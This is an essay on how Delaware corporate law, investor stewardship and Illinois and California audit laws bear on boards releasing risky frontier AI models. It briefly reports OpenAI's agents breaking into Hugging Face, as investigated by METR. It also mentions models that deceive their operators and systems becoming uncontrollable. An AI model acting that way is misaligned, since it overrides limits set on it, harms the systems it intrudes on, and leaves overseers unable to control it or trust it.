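2. A clause on powers could let directors use their authority only for the welfare of diversified investors.
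3. A clause on duties could state that directors owe them to the company for the benefit of its stockholders "as diversified investors". Laster wrote that this "would seem" to change the duty, which is less than a ruling that it does.

By the same reasoning, the founders of an AI company could write a limit on catastrophic risk into its purpose or its directors' powers. This would protect people who own no shares better than a clause protecting diversified investors, who might profit from a reckless release. It would also be more precise than the balancing required of a public benefit corporation. But Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's votes, so the other shareholders could not adopt such a clause over his objection.

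### What directors may do voluntarily

*McRitchie* settles what directors must do, at least in a Delaware trial court. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Compulsion No, Opportunity Yes in the Delaware Law of Externalities* accepts that result but objects to Laster's broad language about serving a single firm. On this view, a board may choose to avoid externalities, though nobody can force it to, because the business judgment rule protects informed and disinterested decisions.

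The argument is that boards already take their shareholders' other investments into account. Diversified investors dislike conglomerates because investors can spread their money themselves, and they often press companies to pay out cash that might have carried the firm through a bad year. Boards go along with them, although an employee or founder with everything in one company might prefer more caution. If directors may take more risk to suit diversified shareholders, they should arguably be allowed to take less for the same reason.

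Gosling is more restrictive. He agrees that directors have wide discretion, but he thinks they usually can't justify harming their own company's long-term prospects by pointing to gains elsewhere in their shareholders' portfolios. The disagreement may matter little to a board that wants to postpone a dangerous release, because it can usually argue that a disaster would ruin the company too. It would matter if the company were likely to prosper while others bore the harm. In either case, a board can still choose to go ahead, and shareholders who object can try to vote it out.

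### The pension trustee's separate duty

A pension trustee's duties to the scheme's members concern the whole portfolio, and *McRitchie* doesn't change that. Gosling sees no fiduciary problem in a trustee accepting a loss at one company to improve the portfolio's overall return. A trustee may therefore ask Alphabet, Google's owner, to do something its directors have no duty to do.

Gosling writes that in most jurisdictions a fiduciary investor may not give up risk-adjusted returns for an environmental or social goal without a clear mandate from the beneficiaries. He proposes two tests for claims based on universal ownership. There must be a credible, evidence-based path from reducing the danger to better risk-adjusted returns for the portfolio, and evidence that investors can achieve the reduction without excessive cost or risk to their clients. He applies the tests to limiting global warming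 to 1.5°C and finds serious doubts about both.

In *Financing Our Final Hour*, Kemp, Belfield and colleagues (2024) take a broader view, arguing that universal owners defeat their own purpose if their companies contribute to global catastrophes, because stock-picking can't avoid a risk to the whole planet. The catastrophes they consider range from the death of 10% to 25% of humanity up to extinction, and they list advanced AI among the possible causes.

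The chapter also offers an argument that doesn't depend on owning the whole market. Universities, churches and some charitable endowments are meant to last forever, and Norway's sovereign wealth fund exists to preserve wealth for future generations. An institution with that purpose has a reason to avoid financing its own destruction, even if the investment pays well until then. This probably gives a trustee a stronger justification than a general appeal to ethics, because prudence depends on the trust's purposes. The chapter concedes that promises of permanence don't reliably change behavior, and notes that most of the money flowing into Norway's fund comes from oil and gas.

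### Whether AI safety is best for the portfolio

Gosling did not apply his tests to frontier AI. The first test looks easy to pass, since companies would pay no dividends if the economy collapsed, but a trustee has to choose a particular goal, such as delaying one release for six months of testing. The delay benefits the portfolio only if it lowers the chance of ruin by more than the share of the portfolio's value that it costs, and nobody can estimate that reduction with much confidence.

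In the river example, the founder wanted to dump because the harm fell on others. Human extinction would kill the founder of an AI company too, but he may still accept more risk than a fund would because he has more to gain. If both maximize expected value, a founder whose fortune would triple accepts up to a 67% chance of ruin, while a fund whose whole portfolio would rise by 5% accepts up to 4.8%.

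The fund would accept much less risk than the founder, which is the best financial argument for giving universal owners more influence over AI. But a 4.8% chance of human extinction is still appalling, and the calculation permits it only because it counts extinction as nothing more than the loss of the portfolio. A worker with $50,000 in her pension would presumably not sell her life for that sum, but a trustee limited to financial returns would count her death as a $50,000 loss.

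Discounting causes a further problem. Tallarita objects that financial markets give too little weight to climate damage because most of it lies far in the future. At 7% a year, a loss of $1 billion in 30 years counts as about $130 million today. An AI catastrophe within five years would be discounted much less, but the lives of people born a century later would still count for almost nothing.

A trustee can more easily defend requests that cost little, such as independent testing, publication of the results and regular reports to the board. Gosling similarly thinks the extreme harm from runaway warming lets investors adopt climate goals in good faith, but that modest goals are more likely to pass his tests. A demand to halt all training would need much stronger evidence, especially from a pension fund whose members would lose money immediately.

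### Whether investors can bring it about

In the river example, if the fund stops the manufacturer, a privately owned rival in which the fund has no stake may do the same dumping. The fund would then have given up its $0.5 billion gain and still risk losing $1.5 billion. Stopping the manufacturer leaves the fund better off only if the chance that such a rival replaces it is below two-thirds. Kahan and Rock raise this objection about carbon emissions, which private or state-owned companies may increase as listed ones cut back. The objection may be more serious for frontier AI, where a developer that pauses could lose customers and staff to a rival within months.

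Ownership is another obstacle. Private developers have no annual public meeting where shareholders can question them. Shareholders in listed companies can submit proposals, but founders often control the vote. Glass Lewis' *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) puts the founders' voting power at 60.8% at Meta and 52.9% at Alphabet, although they own less than 20% of each company's economic value.

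The table gives 2026 results from Glass Lewis, a firm that advises investors on how to vote. The last column estimates support among other shareholders, assuming that all shares were voted and the founders opposed each proposal. Since some shareholders don't vote, the true figures are probably a little higher.

| Proposal | Company | Support, all votes | Estimated support without founders |
|---|---|---|---|
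| One vote for every share | Alphabet | 31.2% | 66% |
| One vote for every share | Meta | 26.5% | 68% |
| Report on data used for AI | Alphabet | 12.3% | 26% |
| Report on data used for AI | Meta | 10.2% | 26% |
| AI oversight by the board's audit committee | Alphabet | 3.7% | 8% |

The founders' control decided the votes on share structure, but the AI proposals would have failed even without it. In PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, supporters of board oversight point out that Microsoft, Cisco and others have already made a committee responsible for AI or its risks. Glass Lewis suggests that investors were reluctant to overrule a board without a clear problem and a sensible remedy, and may have worried about overloading audit committees.

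Average support for shareholder proposals on AI at Alphabet, Amazon and Meta fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 9.8% in 2025 and 7.6% in 2026. Campaigners at Open MIC calculated in *2024 Shareholder Votes Send Strong Message to Meta and Alphabet* (2024) that a proposal on AI-generated misinformation won 56.3% of the independent vote at Meta. The next year, Alphabet defeated three requests for reports on AI's risks to free speech, public welfare and human rights, according to Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Rejects Studying AI Risk on Human Rights, Free Speech* (2025). Proposals have also become easier to keep off the ballot. In November 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission announced that it would not review companies' requests to exclude proposals that season. Amazon wanted to exclude seven in 2026, and none of them reached a vote.

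None of the AI proposals that Glass Lewis describes concerns a catastrophe caused by a frontier model. The most popular, which won 18.4% of the vote at Amazon, was a request for the company to explain how data centers and AI would affect its climate targets. SOC Investment Group's *Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges that AI may pose existential risks, but in its proposals at Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, the group asks the companies to disclose their revenue from AI and the return on the money they spend on it.

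Investors can also press a company without a shareholder vote. In June 2026, Norway's sovereign wealth fund backed an investor coalition's push for Alphabet to explain how it monitors governments' use of its cloud and AI services, as Nolan (2026) reported in *World’s largest sovereign wealth fund backs push for Google oversight*. The coalition's investors manage $1.15 trillion. Their request is more closely related to safety than a question about revenue would be, but it concerns how customers use the technology, not whether Alphabet should train a dangerous model.

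### Money, lobbying and regulation

Selling shares in protest has little direct effect on a company, because the buyer pays the seller and the company's funds stay the same. Kemp and colleagues find that divestment campaigns have done little financial damage to tobacco or arms companies. Investors could have more effect on private AI developers by refusing to provide new money, because these developers need to raise large sums.

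In *How Many AI Regulators Has the Pope?* (Nepal News, 2026), Alex Friedman, a former finance chief of the Gates Foundation, proposes a pact among large investors. Sovereign funds, public pensions and endowments control more than $75 trillion, he writes, and enough of them could agree to provide capital only to companies that meet set standards of AI oversight. High-risk companies would need independent safety audits, and a nonprofit would collect and publish data on members' exposure.

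Friedman calls existential risk a "specific, quantifiable" financial risk, which overstates what anyone can measure. He also sees no antitrust problem, since members would share benchmarks through a neutral body without coordinating their portfolios. But setting a common condition for receiving capital looks more like coordination than sharing benchmarks does. According to ECGI's *The Battle for Investor Influence*, the legal scholar Madison Condon lists antitrust scrutiny, fiduciary limits and conflicts of interest among the main barriers to stewardship by large investors.

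Even without those barriers, investor pressure would be a poor substitute for regulation. Investors usually know less than the developer about what a new model can do, and they have no power to inspect it. The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani argue that the fund managers who vote many of the shares may care more about attracting clients than about results. A regulator can demand the test results and apply the same rule to every developer in its jurisdiction, listed or private, which also makes a careful company less likely to lose business to a careless one.

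Investors can help bring such rules about. For example, a pension fund that can't outvote Zuckerberg can ask a legislature to regulate Meta. Gosling recommends that investors lobby governments directly and press companies to lobby in line with their public promises. Kemp and colleagues point to landmines and cluster munitions, where investor campaigns worked closely with the political movements that won international treaties banning the weapons.

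## Smith v. Van Gorkom and deference to informed boards

Investors can ask a company to delay a dangerous release, but its board makes the decision, and American courts rarely second-guess a board that has informed itself. In Smith v. Van Gorkom (1985), the Delaware Supreme Court ruled against the directors of Trans Union, a railcar-leasing company, because they had decided to sell it without finding out what it was worth. The plaintiffs did not accuse them of fraud or self-dealing.

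### The sale of Trans Union

In 1980 Trans Union had plenty of cash but too little taxable income to use its tax credits. Jerome Van Gorkom, its chairman and chief executive, was nearing the retirement age of 65 and began considering a sale of the company. The finance chief, Donald Romans, had made rough calculations for a leveraged buyout, a purchase financed mostly with borrowed money. He found that the company's cash flow could easily repay the debt at $50 a share, but that $60 would be very difficult. Van Gorkom said he would take $55 each for his own 75,000 shares.

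Horsey's majority opinion in *Smith v. Van Gorkom* recounts that on 13 September Van Gorkom visited Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially, suggested a price of $55 and showed him how to finance it. Within five days Pritzker was ready to make the offer and wanted an answer by the evening of Sunday 21 September. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon the day before, without telling most of the directors what it was about or inviting the company's investment bank. He told his senior managers an hour before the meeting, and all of them opposed the sale except the two who already knew about it. Romans thought the price was too low and that the terms would discourage other bidders.

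The directors heard a 20-minute oral presentation. Copies of the merger agreement arrived too late for them to study. Van Gorkom did not tell them that he had proposed the price himself, or that he had based it on what a buyer could finance. Romans told them that $55 was at the beginning of the range of fair prices, and nobody asked him why. After about two hours they approved a sale worth roughly $690 million. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting for the opening of the Chicago Lyric Opera, before he or any other director had read it.

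In February 1981, holders of 69.9% of the shares voted for the sale and holders of 7.25% voted against it. The trial court ruled for the directors because they had considered the offer three times over four months. The Supreme Court reversed and found them grossly negligent. They had not learned how Van Gorkom arrived at the price or what the company was worth, and they had decided in two hours although no emergency required it.

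The directors pointed out that $55 was far above the market price of $38. Horsey replied that the directors believed the market undervalued the company, so a premium over that price was weak evidence of the company's value. The directors also relied on their business experience. Four of the five outside directors ran companies, and the fifth had been dean of the University of Chicago's business school, but their experience could not replace facts that none of them had asked for. The shareholders' vote did not protect the directors because the board had not told the shareholders everything material.

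The court ordered the directors to make up the difference if the shares had been worth more than $55. The parties later settled for $23.5 million, most of which came from insurers and the Pritzkers. The legal scholar Stephen Bainbridge, quoted in Delaware Litigation's *Smith v. Van Gorkom Revisited* (2008), called the case arguably the most important corporate law decision of the 20th century. Mitchell (2023), in *Proceduralism*, counts it as the first of three Delaware decisions within 18 months that weakened the business judgment rule.

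### What an informed decision requires

The legal test was whether the directors had informed themselves of all the material information "reasonably available to them". Horsey did not require an outside valuation or a fairness opinion, which is a financial adviser's written view that a price is fair. But his criticisms of the board give a fairly practical account of what deliberation involves. The last column suggests what each part would mean for a board deciding whether to release a frontier model.

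| Element | What happened at Trans Union | Counterpart for a model release |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Two hours, no notice, and the buyer's deadline | Enough time to read the test results and ask for more tests |
| Documents | No agreement, summary or valuation | The full test report, including the failures |
| Questions | Nobody asked Romans about his price range | How the testers estimated the risk and what they left out |
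| Alternatives | The board did not reserve the right to seek other bids | Delay, release to fewer customers, or no release |
| Dissent | The board did not learn how widely managers opposed the sale | A direct hearing for staff who object |
| Record | The minutes omitted conditions the directors later said they had set | Written reasons and the level of risk the board accepted |

Directors have to do more than take time to read whatever management gives them. With 36 hours left before the deadline, the Trans Union directors could have asked Romans for a proper study or asked Pritzker for an extension, and Horsey criticized them for trying neither.

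It is less clear what directors must do when nobody yet has the information they need. Romans, Trans Union's chief financial officer, could have valued a railcar business in a weekend by well-known methods. Finding out whether a new training method produces a model that deceives its operators might take a year of research, and the research might fail. A court could decide that such knowledge was not reasonably available, and the board could then satisfy *Van Gorkom* while knowing very little about the danger, provided nobody else knew much more.

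Trans Union's board also had more than four months between its vote and the shareholders' vote to correct its mistake. The directors argued that their later meetings made the decision an informed one. Horsey considered whether those meetings had repaired the original failure and concluded that they had not. On 8 October, for example, the board approved amendments it had not seen, and the final text made it harder to accept another offer. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot correct the decision afterward, so its board must deliberate beforehand.

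### Delaware's answer to the decision

In 1986, Delaware's legislature added section 102(b)(7) to its corporation law, which permits the exculpation clauses described earlier. These clauses cannot remove liability for disloyalty, bad faith, intentional misconduct or a knowing violation of the law.

If Trans Union had had an exculpation clause, its directors would probably have owed no damages for their uninformed vote, since Horsey presumed that they had acted in good faith. Even without such a clause, gross negligence is hard to prove. *Court of Chancery Defines Unreasonable*, a note by the law firm Morris James on a 2008 case, describes it as conduct so unreasonable that nobody else could have made the same decision, and adds that courts rarely find it. *Van Gorkom* therefore remains a good guide to how directors ought to behave, but it doesn't reliably predict what they will pay in damages.

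### Why courts defer

A court won't ask whether directors made a wise decision unless a plaintiff can rebut the business judgment rule's presumption in their favor. Chandler (2009), in *In Re Citigroup Inc. Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, quotes an earlier Delaware opinion under which directors aren't liable just because a judge thinks their decision was "stupid", "egregious" or "irrational", as long as they used a rational process or tried in good faith to advance the company's interests.

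Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors over huge losses on subprime mortgages, home loans to people with weak credit. They listed warnings they said the board should have heeded, starting with a newspaper column about a housing bubble in May 2005 and including later bankruptcies among lenders. Chancellor William Chandler of Delaware's Court of Chancery dismissed almost the whole suit. The bank had a committee to monitor its risks, which met 11 times in 2006 and 12 times in 2007. He thought the warnings showed at most that the directors had made bad business decisions. He allowed one claim to proceed, over a departure package for the chief executive that included $68 million, an office, and a car and driver.

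Chandler's main concern was hindsight bias, people's tendency to exaggerate how predictable an outcome was once they know it. After a large loss, a court can hardly tell whether the directors misjudged the risk or judged it correctly and were unlucky. He also asked why, if directors were liable for failing to foresee a crash, they should not also be liable for failing to bet on one.

Another reason for deference is that judges lack business experience. In *Athalie Doris Joy v. Nelson L. North*, a 1982 federal appeal, Judge Cardamone argued in a partial dissent that business judgments are intuitive, geared to risk-taking and dependent on changing markets. The majority wanted judges to weigh the likely costs and benefits of letting a shareholder suit continue, and he asked how a court was supposed to quantify corporate morale.

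The majority opinion in that case, by Judge Ralph Winter, also relied on diversification, at a time when, Booth notes, legal scholars were only beginning to recognize the importance of financial ideas. An investor with shares in 100 companies usually wants each of them to take promising risks, because gains at some will offset losses at others. The directors of any one company may be more timid. If a director owns 0.01% of the shares, a project that gains $100 million makes him $10,000 richer, but if it fails, a court could order him to repay the whole loss. LexPlug's *Gagliardi v. TriFoods International, Inc* describes that 1996 Delaware decision as a similar economic justification of the business judgment rule, which encourages boards to take rational risks.

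Finally, shareholders have other protections. They choose which companies to invest in, partly by the quality of management, and can sell their shares or vote the directors out if they dislike the results.

### Whether those reasons hold when everyone is at risk

If a release killed everyone, no judge would be left to overestimate, in hindsight, how foreseeable it was. Hindsight bias also can't distort a hearing held before the release, because the judge would not yet know the outcome. It remains a fair worry in a suit over a smaller accident.

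The argument from inexperience is stronger, since most judges would find a frontier model harder to understand than a mortgage portfolio. But courts hold surgeons to ordinary negligence with the help of expert witnesses, even though most judges couldn't perform surgery. Directors probably know better than a judge whether customers will pay for a model, but running a company doesn't teach anyone how much danger strangers should have to bear.

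Even diversified shareholders have good reason to want caution here, because their other companies would not survive such a failure either, as the discussion of *Amory* showed. Diversification therefore does not support deference.

Shareholders can protect themselves by selling their shares or voting out directors, but someone in Nairobi who owns no shares in an American developer can do neither. Investors may also push a board away from protecting outsiders. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman after concluding that he was "not consistently candid". As Board Agenda reported, investors including Microsoft pressed the board, and he returned within a week alongside new directors. The board had not given safety as its reason, but directors responsible for upholding a charter that promised benefits to all humanity still could not withstand pressure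 from investors seeking a return.

StudyBuddy Pro's *Joy v. North* reproduces a comparison that helps explain this deference. A driver who misjudges his speed and injures a pedestrian will probably have to pay damages, while an executive who misjudges consumer tastes almost never will. The executive's mistake mainly hurts people who chose to invest with him, whereas the pedestrian never agreed to the driver's risks. This difference matters more than the usual explanation, that business is uncertain, because driving is uncertain too. The people a frontier model might kill are in the pedestrian's position, yet under the business judgment rule a court would treat the directors who released it like the executive.

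### How a loyal board can approve a terrible gamble

Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion can release a system that has a 99% chance of earning it $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in public harm, which is close to a year of the world's economic output. The company can lose only what it has, so it would pay at most $1 trillion toward the harm. The expected values are:

Company: 0.99 × $100bn − 0.01 × $1,000bn = +$89bn

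Society: 0.99 × $100bn − 0.01 × $100,000bn = −$901bn

A board that reads every document, hears every objection and thinks only of its shareholders may still approve the release. Laster's ruling in *McRitchie* requires directors to serve their own company's stockholders, and these stockholders benefit on balance. The duty of care therefore doesn't require the directors to refuse. They might refuse anyway because they would suffer from the disaster themselves, and the business judgment rule would probably protect that choice too.

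The table shows the same project with other chances of disaster.

| Chance of disaster | Expected value to the company | Expected value to society |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | +$99bn | +$50bn |
| 1% | +$89bn | −$901bn |
| 5% | +$45bn | −$4.9tn |
| 10% | −$10bn | −$9.9tn |

Society should refuse once the chance of disaster exceeds about 0.1%, but the company gains on average until it reaches about 9.1%. If new tests raised the estimate from 0.05% to 5%, society should switch from accepting the risk to refusing it, but the company would still gain on average by going ahead. *Van Gorkom* requires directors to look for such facts, but here the facts would not change what is best for the shareholders.

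The board would also spend too little on safety. Removing the 1% risk entirely would raise the project's expected value to the company from $89 billion to $100 billion, so the company would pay at most $11 billion to do it. For society, removing the risk would be worth just over $1 trillion.

### The case for keeping deference

The example gives the board exact probabilities, which no real board has. In a real dispute, the developer's experts might put the chance of disaster at 0.01% and the plaintiff's experts at 10%, and a judge with no training in the field would have to choose between them. The technology could also change several times during the case. In *Van Gorkom*, the Delaware Supreme Court ruled more than four years after the board's meeting.

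Holding back a useful system also deprives the public of its benefits. The calculation for society includes only the company's profit as a benefit, but a model that helped to cure diseases could be worth far more to its users than they paid for it. If a successful release also brought the public more than about $910 billion in benefits, society would gain on average despite the 1% risk. This is a good reason to weigh benefits against harms, but a weaker reason to let the board do the weighing, because a board that looks only at shareholders will leave out most of the public's benefits and losses.

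The strongest argument for deference is probably that liability could make boards behave worse. Directors afraid of a lawsuit might order a 2,000-page report after making up their minds, and a board can meet all six requirements in the table on deliberation without any of them changing its decision. Staff might stop writing down their worries because a plaintiff could later find the records. Liability could also favor delay, since people injured by a release can point to their injuries, but usually no one can show that an earlier release would have saved patients who died waiting for a treatment.

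These objections apply mainly to damages awarded after the event. They are weaker against a hearing held before a release, where nobody has to pay and the judge decides only whether the release may go ahead. The judge would still have to choose between the experts.

### Stricter review and public regulation

Ram LLP's *Delaware’s Business Judgment Rule* notes that Delaware courts have developed stricter standards of review for some board decisions. In *Unocal*, for example, the Delaware Supreme Court greatly expanded judicial review of takeovers. *Zapata v. Maldonado* (1981), which Cardamone criticized in his dissent, applies when a committee of directors asks a court to end a shareholder suit against their colleagues. The judge may first check that the committee was independent and thorough, and then apply his own business judgment. Judges therefore sometimes look at the merits when a board's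 motives are suspect.

A reformer could extend this approach to catastrophic risk. Before a release, a court could require the board to show reasonable grounds for believing that the chance of disaster is below a stated limit, and could forbid the release if the board failed to do so. This would reverse the usual presumption in the board's favor and avoid relying on damages that nobody could pay.

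But stricter review would achieve little if the directors' duty stayed the same. In the example, even a demanding judge who asked whether the release served the stockholders would find that it did, by $89 billion. The law would also have to change whose losses count. Delaware's public benefit corporation statute partly does this by adding the interests of other people affected. But a court can reject only an extreme decision under the statute, using a test close to the one Chandler used for wasting corporate assets. A board that sincerely estimated the risk at 0.05% would almost certainly pass.

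After Altman's return to OpenAI, Roberto Tallarita wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* that corporate governance can't handle the problem. According to Board Agenda's summary of the article, he argues that by the time an AI system becomes uncontrollable, it will be too late for a safety-minded board to "pull the plug", and that only governments can regulate risks of this kind.

Tallarita doubts that a clever corporate structure can hold back the profit motive for long, a problem the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales call "amoral drift". He says that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of both its investors and its executives. He thinks independent directors also need a reason to pursue the social goal, such as outside scrutiny of their decisions. He also wants boards to have more "cognitive distance" from developers, meaning they should see the dangers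 differently from the people who build the systems. He suspects the board that dismissed Altman had too little of it because it included so many AI experts, and that its replacement, with more conventional business people, may also have had too little.

The worked example supports Tallarita's main conclusion. A regulator can count the full $100 trillion, while a board that serves its stockholders has no duty to count more than $1 trillion of it. The regulator would face the same uncertainty as a judge, but it could employ specialists and set a limit before anyone sued. Tallarita accepts that good corporate governance can help until governments take on the task. Until then, the public depends heavily on directors willing to be more careful than the law requires.

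### What deference does not cover

The business judgment rule has several limits that could apply to a steward. One is that it does not protect an uninformed decision. Directors who approved a release on a chief executive's 20-minute summary, without seeing the test results, would be in much the same position as Trans Union's board.

The rule does not protect a conflicted decision either. If most of the directors stood to profit personally from a release in a way the other shareholders would not, a court could require them to prove that the decision was fair. A board that knowingly ignores its duty to monitor safety acts in bad faith, which the rule also does not protect.

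The business judgment rule also does not protect directors who knowingly break the law for profit, as Laster noted in *McRitchie*. A company's own safety policy does not have the force of law. Citigroup's shareholders relied partly on the duties in its risk committee's charter, and Chandler answered that "aspirational" standards in internal documents do not determine directors' liability. A court might treat a developer's published promise not to release a model above a certain level of danger the same way. If a statute set the same limit, the rule would not protect directors who knowingly exceeded it.

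## Rural/Metro, AI audit laws and reliance on outside opinions

Trans Union's directors had no valuation to rely on when they sold the company. Delaware law protects directors who rely on expert advice, which gives them a good reason to get one. A board deciding whether to release a frontier model could seek the same protection by hiring an outside assessor to test the model and acting on the report. The report's value to anyone else depends on who wrote it, who paid for it and what question it answers.

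### The conditions for relying on an expert

Section 141(e) of Delaware's *General Corporation Law* makes a director "fully protected" when he relies in good faith on the company's records or on reports from its officers, employees and board committees. The same protection applies when he relies on an outsider, if he reasonably believes the subject is within the outsider's expert competence and the outsider was chosen with reasonable care on the company's behalf.

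Good faith requires the director to honestly believe the advice. If he knows that management cut a safety test from six weeks to one, he can't treat the result as though the test had run in full.

The condition on selection allows someone other than the board to choose the expert, even a chief executive who is eager to release a model. But directors who left the choice to the chief executive without asking how it was made would have trouble showing that anyone took reasonable care.

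The condition on competence may be the hardest to meet for frontier AI. A biologist can judge whether a model gives useful instructions for making a dangerous virus, but that expertise doesn't extend to whether the public should bear a 1-in-1,000 chance that somebody follows them. A director shouldn't expect the biologist's report to protect him on that point.

### What a fairness opinion leaves out

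The most familiar outside report in corporate law is the fairness opinion, which covers only whether the price is financially fair to the shareholders on a given date. The investment bank that writes it usually takes management's forecasts as given and uses standard methods to estimate a range of values. If the range runs from $14 to $21 a share, the bank can call $15 fair even if another buyer would pay $20. The bank normally gives no view on whether the board should sell at all or could have found a better deal.

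The bank's fee often depends on closing the deal. Suppose a buyer offers $700 million for a company and the bank will receive 1% of the price if the sale goes through. If the board holds out for $770 million, there is an 80% chance that the buyer agrees and a 20% chance that it walks away, leaving a company worth $650 million.

Shareholders, if the board holds out: 0.8 × $770m + 0.2 × $650m = $746m

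Bank, if the board holds out: 0.8 × $7.7m = $6.16m

On average, holding out earns the shareholders $46 million more than closing at once, but it earns the bank $840,000 less than the $7 million it would get from the quick sale. The bank can get that sale without lying by choosing slightly more pessimistic assumptions, which lower the valuation range until $700 million looks generous.

### The sale of Rural/Metro

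The Delaware Supreme Court's decision in *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis* (2015) describes how a special committee of directors at Rural/Metro, an ambulance company, started an auction of the company without seriously exploring the alternatives. The full board approved the committee's actions afterward. The main adviser, the bank RBC Capital Markets, hoped to use its role in the sale to win a part in financing a separate deal involving one of Rural/Metro's competitors, and the board did nothing to address this conflict. The board had a second financial adviser but treated its advice as secondary, and there was evidence that the directors did not know enough about the company's value.

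On 30 June 2011, an affiliate of the private equity firm Warburg Pincus bought Rural/Metro for $17.25 a share, according to Potter Anderson's *RBC Capital Markets, LLC v. Jervis*. Shareholders sued, and Vice Chancellor Laster ruled against RBC in 2014. The Supreme Court affirmed his decision the next year. The proxy statement, the document shareholders receive before a vote, included RBC's valuation analysis, and the court upheld the finding that it contained material falsehoods. Damages were $4.17 a share, which implies that the shares were worth $21.42 and the buyer paid about 19% too little.

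RBC owed the shareholders nearly $76 million. Shearman & Sterling (2015) described this as the first time Delaware's highest court had held a financial adviser liable to shareholders for aiding and abetting a board's breach of duty. RBC could not demand a contribution from directors whom the company's exculpation clause would have protected, so an adviser can owe large damages for a breach even when the directors owe nothing.

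That threat should discourage dishonest advice more than careless advice. Micheletti (2016) emphasized in *Delaware Supreme Court Provides Guidance on Aiding-and-Abetting Liability for Financial Advisors* that shareholders must prove the adviser acted with scienter, meaning that it knew what it was doing. A bank that made an honest mistake in its spreadsheet would not be liable on this ground.

The court also explained that directors who rely on an adviser must be active and reasonably informed, and must identify and respond to the adviser's conflicts of interest. They may consent to some conflicts, but they should then keep asking about them, since the adviser may be the only one who has the information. They don't have to investigate the adviser continually, which would defeat the purpose of hiring one.

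The law firm Skadden (2014) had already warned after Laster's decision that section 141(e) protected conscientious directors less than its wording suggests. The Supreme Court's opinion gives one reason for concern, since a court can find that directors in a sale of control breached their duty merely by acting unreasonably, even though they owe damages only if they were grossly negligent.

Courts apply the stricter review used in *Rural/Metro* to the sale of a company, and nothing suggests that they would extend it to the release of an AI model. Under the business judgment rule, shareholders would find it harder to prove that the board breached its duty, and without a breach they could not hold a dishonest safety assessor liable for aiding one. The case is therefore more useful as guidance on choosing an assessor.

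The case also doesn't establish whether fairness opinions usually improve decisions. Shareholders sue over deals that look bad, so bad advice is overrepresented in lawsuits. If a bank talks a board out of a poor offer, there is no deal to sue over. Comparing deals with and without opinions would be misleading too if boards sought opinions mainly when they expected trouble. The case supports the narrower conclusion that advice from someone with a stake in the outcome can mislead the people it is supposed to inform, and that a second adviser is little help if the board doesn't listen.

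### Comparing a price with a danger

AI safety assessments have some of the same weaknesses. In August 2026, METR, a nonprofit that studies what AI models can do, published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, OpenAI supplied about $400,000 in free credits for the work. METR spent them on a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. The table compares this investigation with a typical fairness opinion and with the yearly audit Illinois will require from 2028.

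| | Fairness opinion | METR's Hugging Face investigation | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The company, often only if the deal closes | OpenAI gave free credits | The developer, whatever the result |
| Question | Is the price fair? | How did the agents behave, reason and cooperate? | Did the developer comply with the law and its own safety framework? |
| Access | Management's forecasts | Records of the agents' activity | All materials reasonably necessary |
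| Time | Often a few days before a vote | About five weeks after OpenAI learned of its agents' role | Once a year |
| Standard | A range of financial values | No pass mark | Generally accepted auditing standards |
| Publication | Summary sent to shareholders | METR published a report | The developer publishes a redacted copy |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

Free credits are a much weaker incentive than a fee that depends on the result, because METR could spend them whatever it concluded. Using a related model is a different problem. If models in one family tend to miss the same things, the model METR used might have missed something that a rival developer's model would have caught.

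The questions put to banks and AI assessors differ more than their fees do. A bank can compare an offer with market prices and with what buyers paid for similar companies. An assessor of a frontier model has no record of past extinctions to draw on and has to infer the danger from tests of the model's capabilities and behavior. The board also learns more from work like METR's, which describes what happened, than from a one-line conclusion that a release is acceptable.

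### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* applies most of its requirements to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028 they must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. These developers must also hire a third party every year to audit their compliance.

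The Act addresses the kind of conflict that RBC had. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the results. The auditor must see unredacted versions of the published documents, although the developer can forbid copying or require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. Latham & Watkins considers the audit the Act's biggest departure from similar laws in California and New York.

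Even so, the audit only checks whether the developer has complied with a framework it wrote itself, including the thresholds at which a capability counts as dangerous. If the developer promises to add safeguards once a model can do 80% of the steps needed to make a weapon, and its new model can do 79%, an honest auditor could find perfect compliance and the public would still have reason to worry. The audit also happens once a year, so a developer could train, release and replace a model between audits.

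Only the state's attorney general can enforce the Act, according to Wilson Sonsini. The Act provides for civil penalties but gives injured people no right to sue under it.

### California's auditors and verifiers

Governor Newsom signed two California bills on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, requires a state agency to publish criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organizations" with proven expertise in assessing AI risks (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). Verifiers may charge developers market rates but may not accept fees that depend on the result. Developers don't have to hire a verifier. An earlier draft defined the audit as a test of whether a model met minimum requirements, including for safety. In the final version, the audit covers only the internal controls, processes and systems that a developer needs to comply with state law.

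The companion law, *AB 1405* (CalMatters, 2026), creates a public registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not listed from selling these audits from 2029. Auditors can't review their own work, and an auditing firm can't assign anyone who, in the past 12 months, had material responsibility at the developer for the subject of the audit. The report must describe the audit's limits, including gaps in the auditor's access, which makes it harder for a board to claim later that it mistook a partial test for a complete one. But the auditor has to give the report only to the developer, and the law doesn't require publication.

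An early draft would also have barred auditors from taking a job with the developer for a year after the audit. The enacted version bars an individual auditor from seeking or accepting such a job only while taking part in the audit. An auditor who hopes for a well-paid job with the developer afterward may therefore hesitate to write a harsh report, much as a bank's hope for the next deal may influence its advice.

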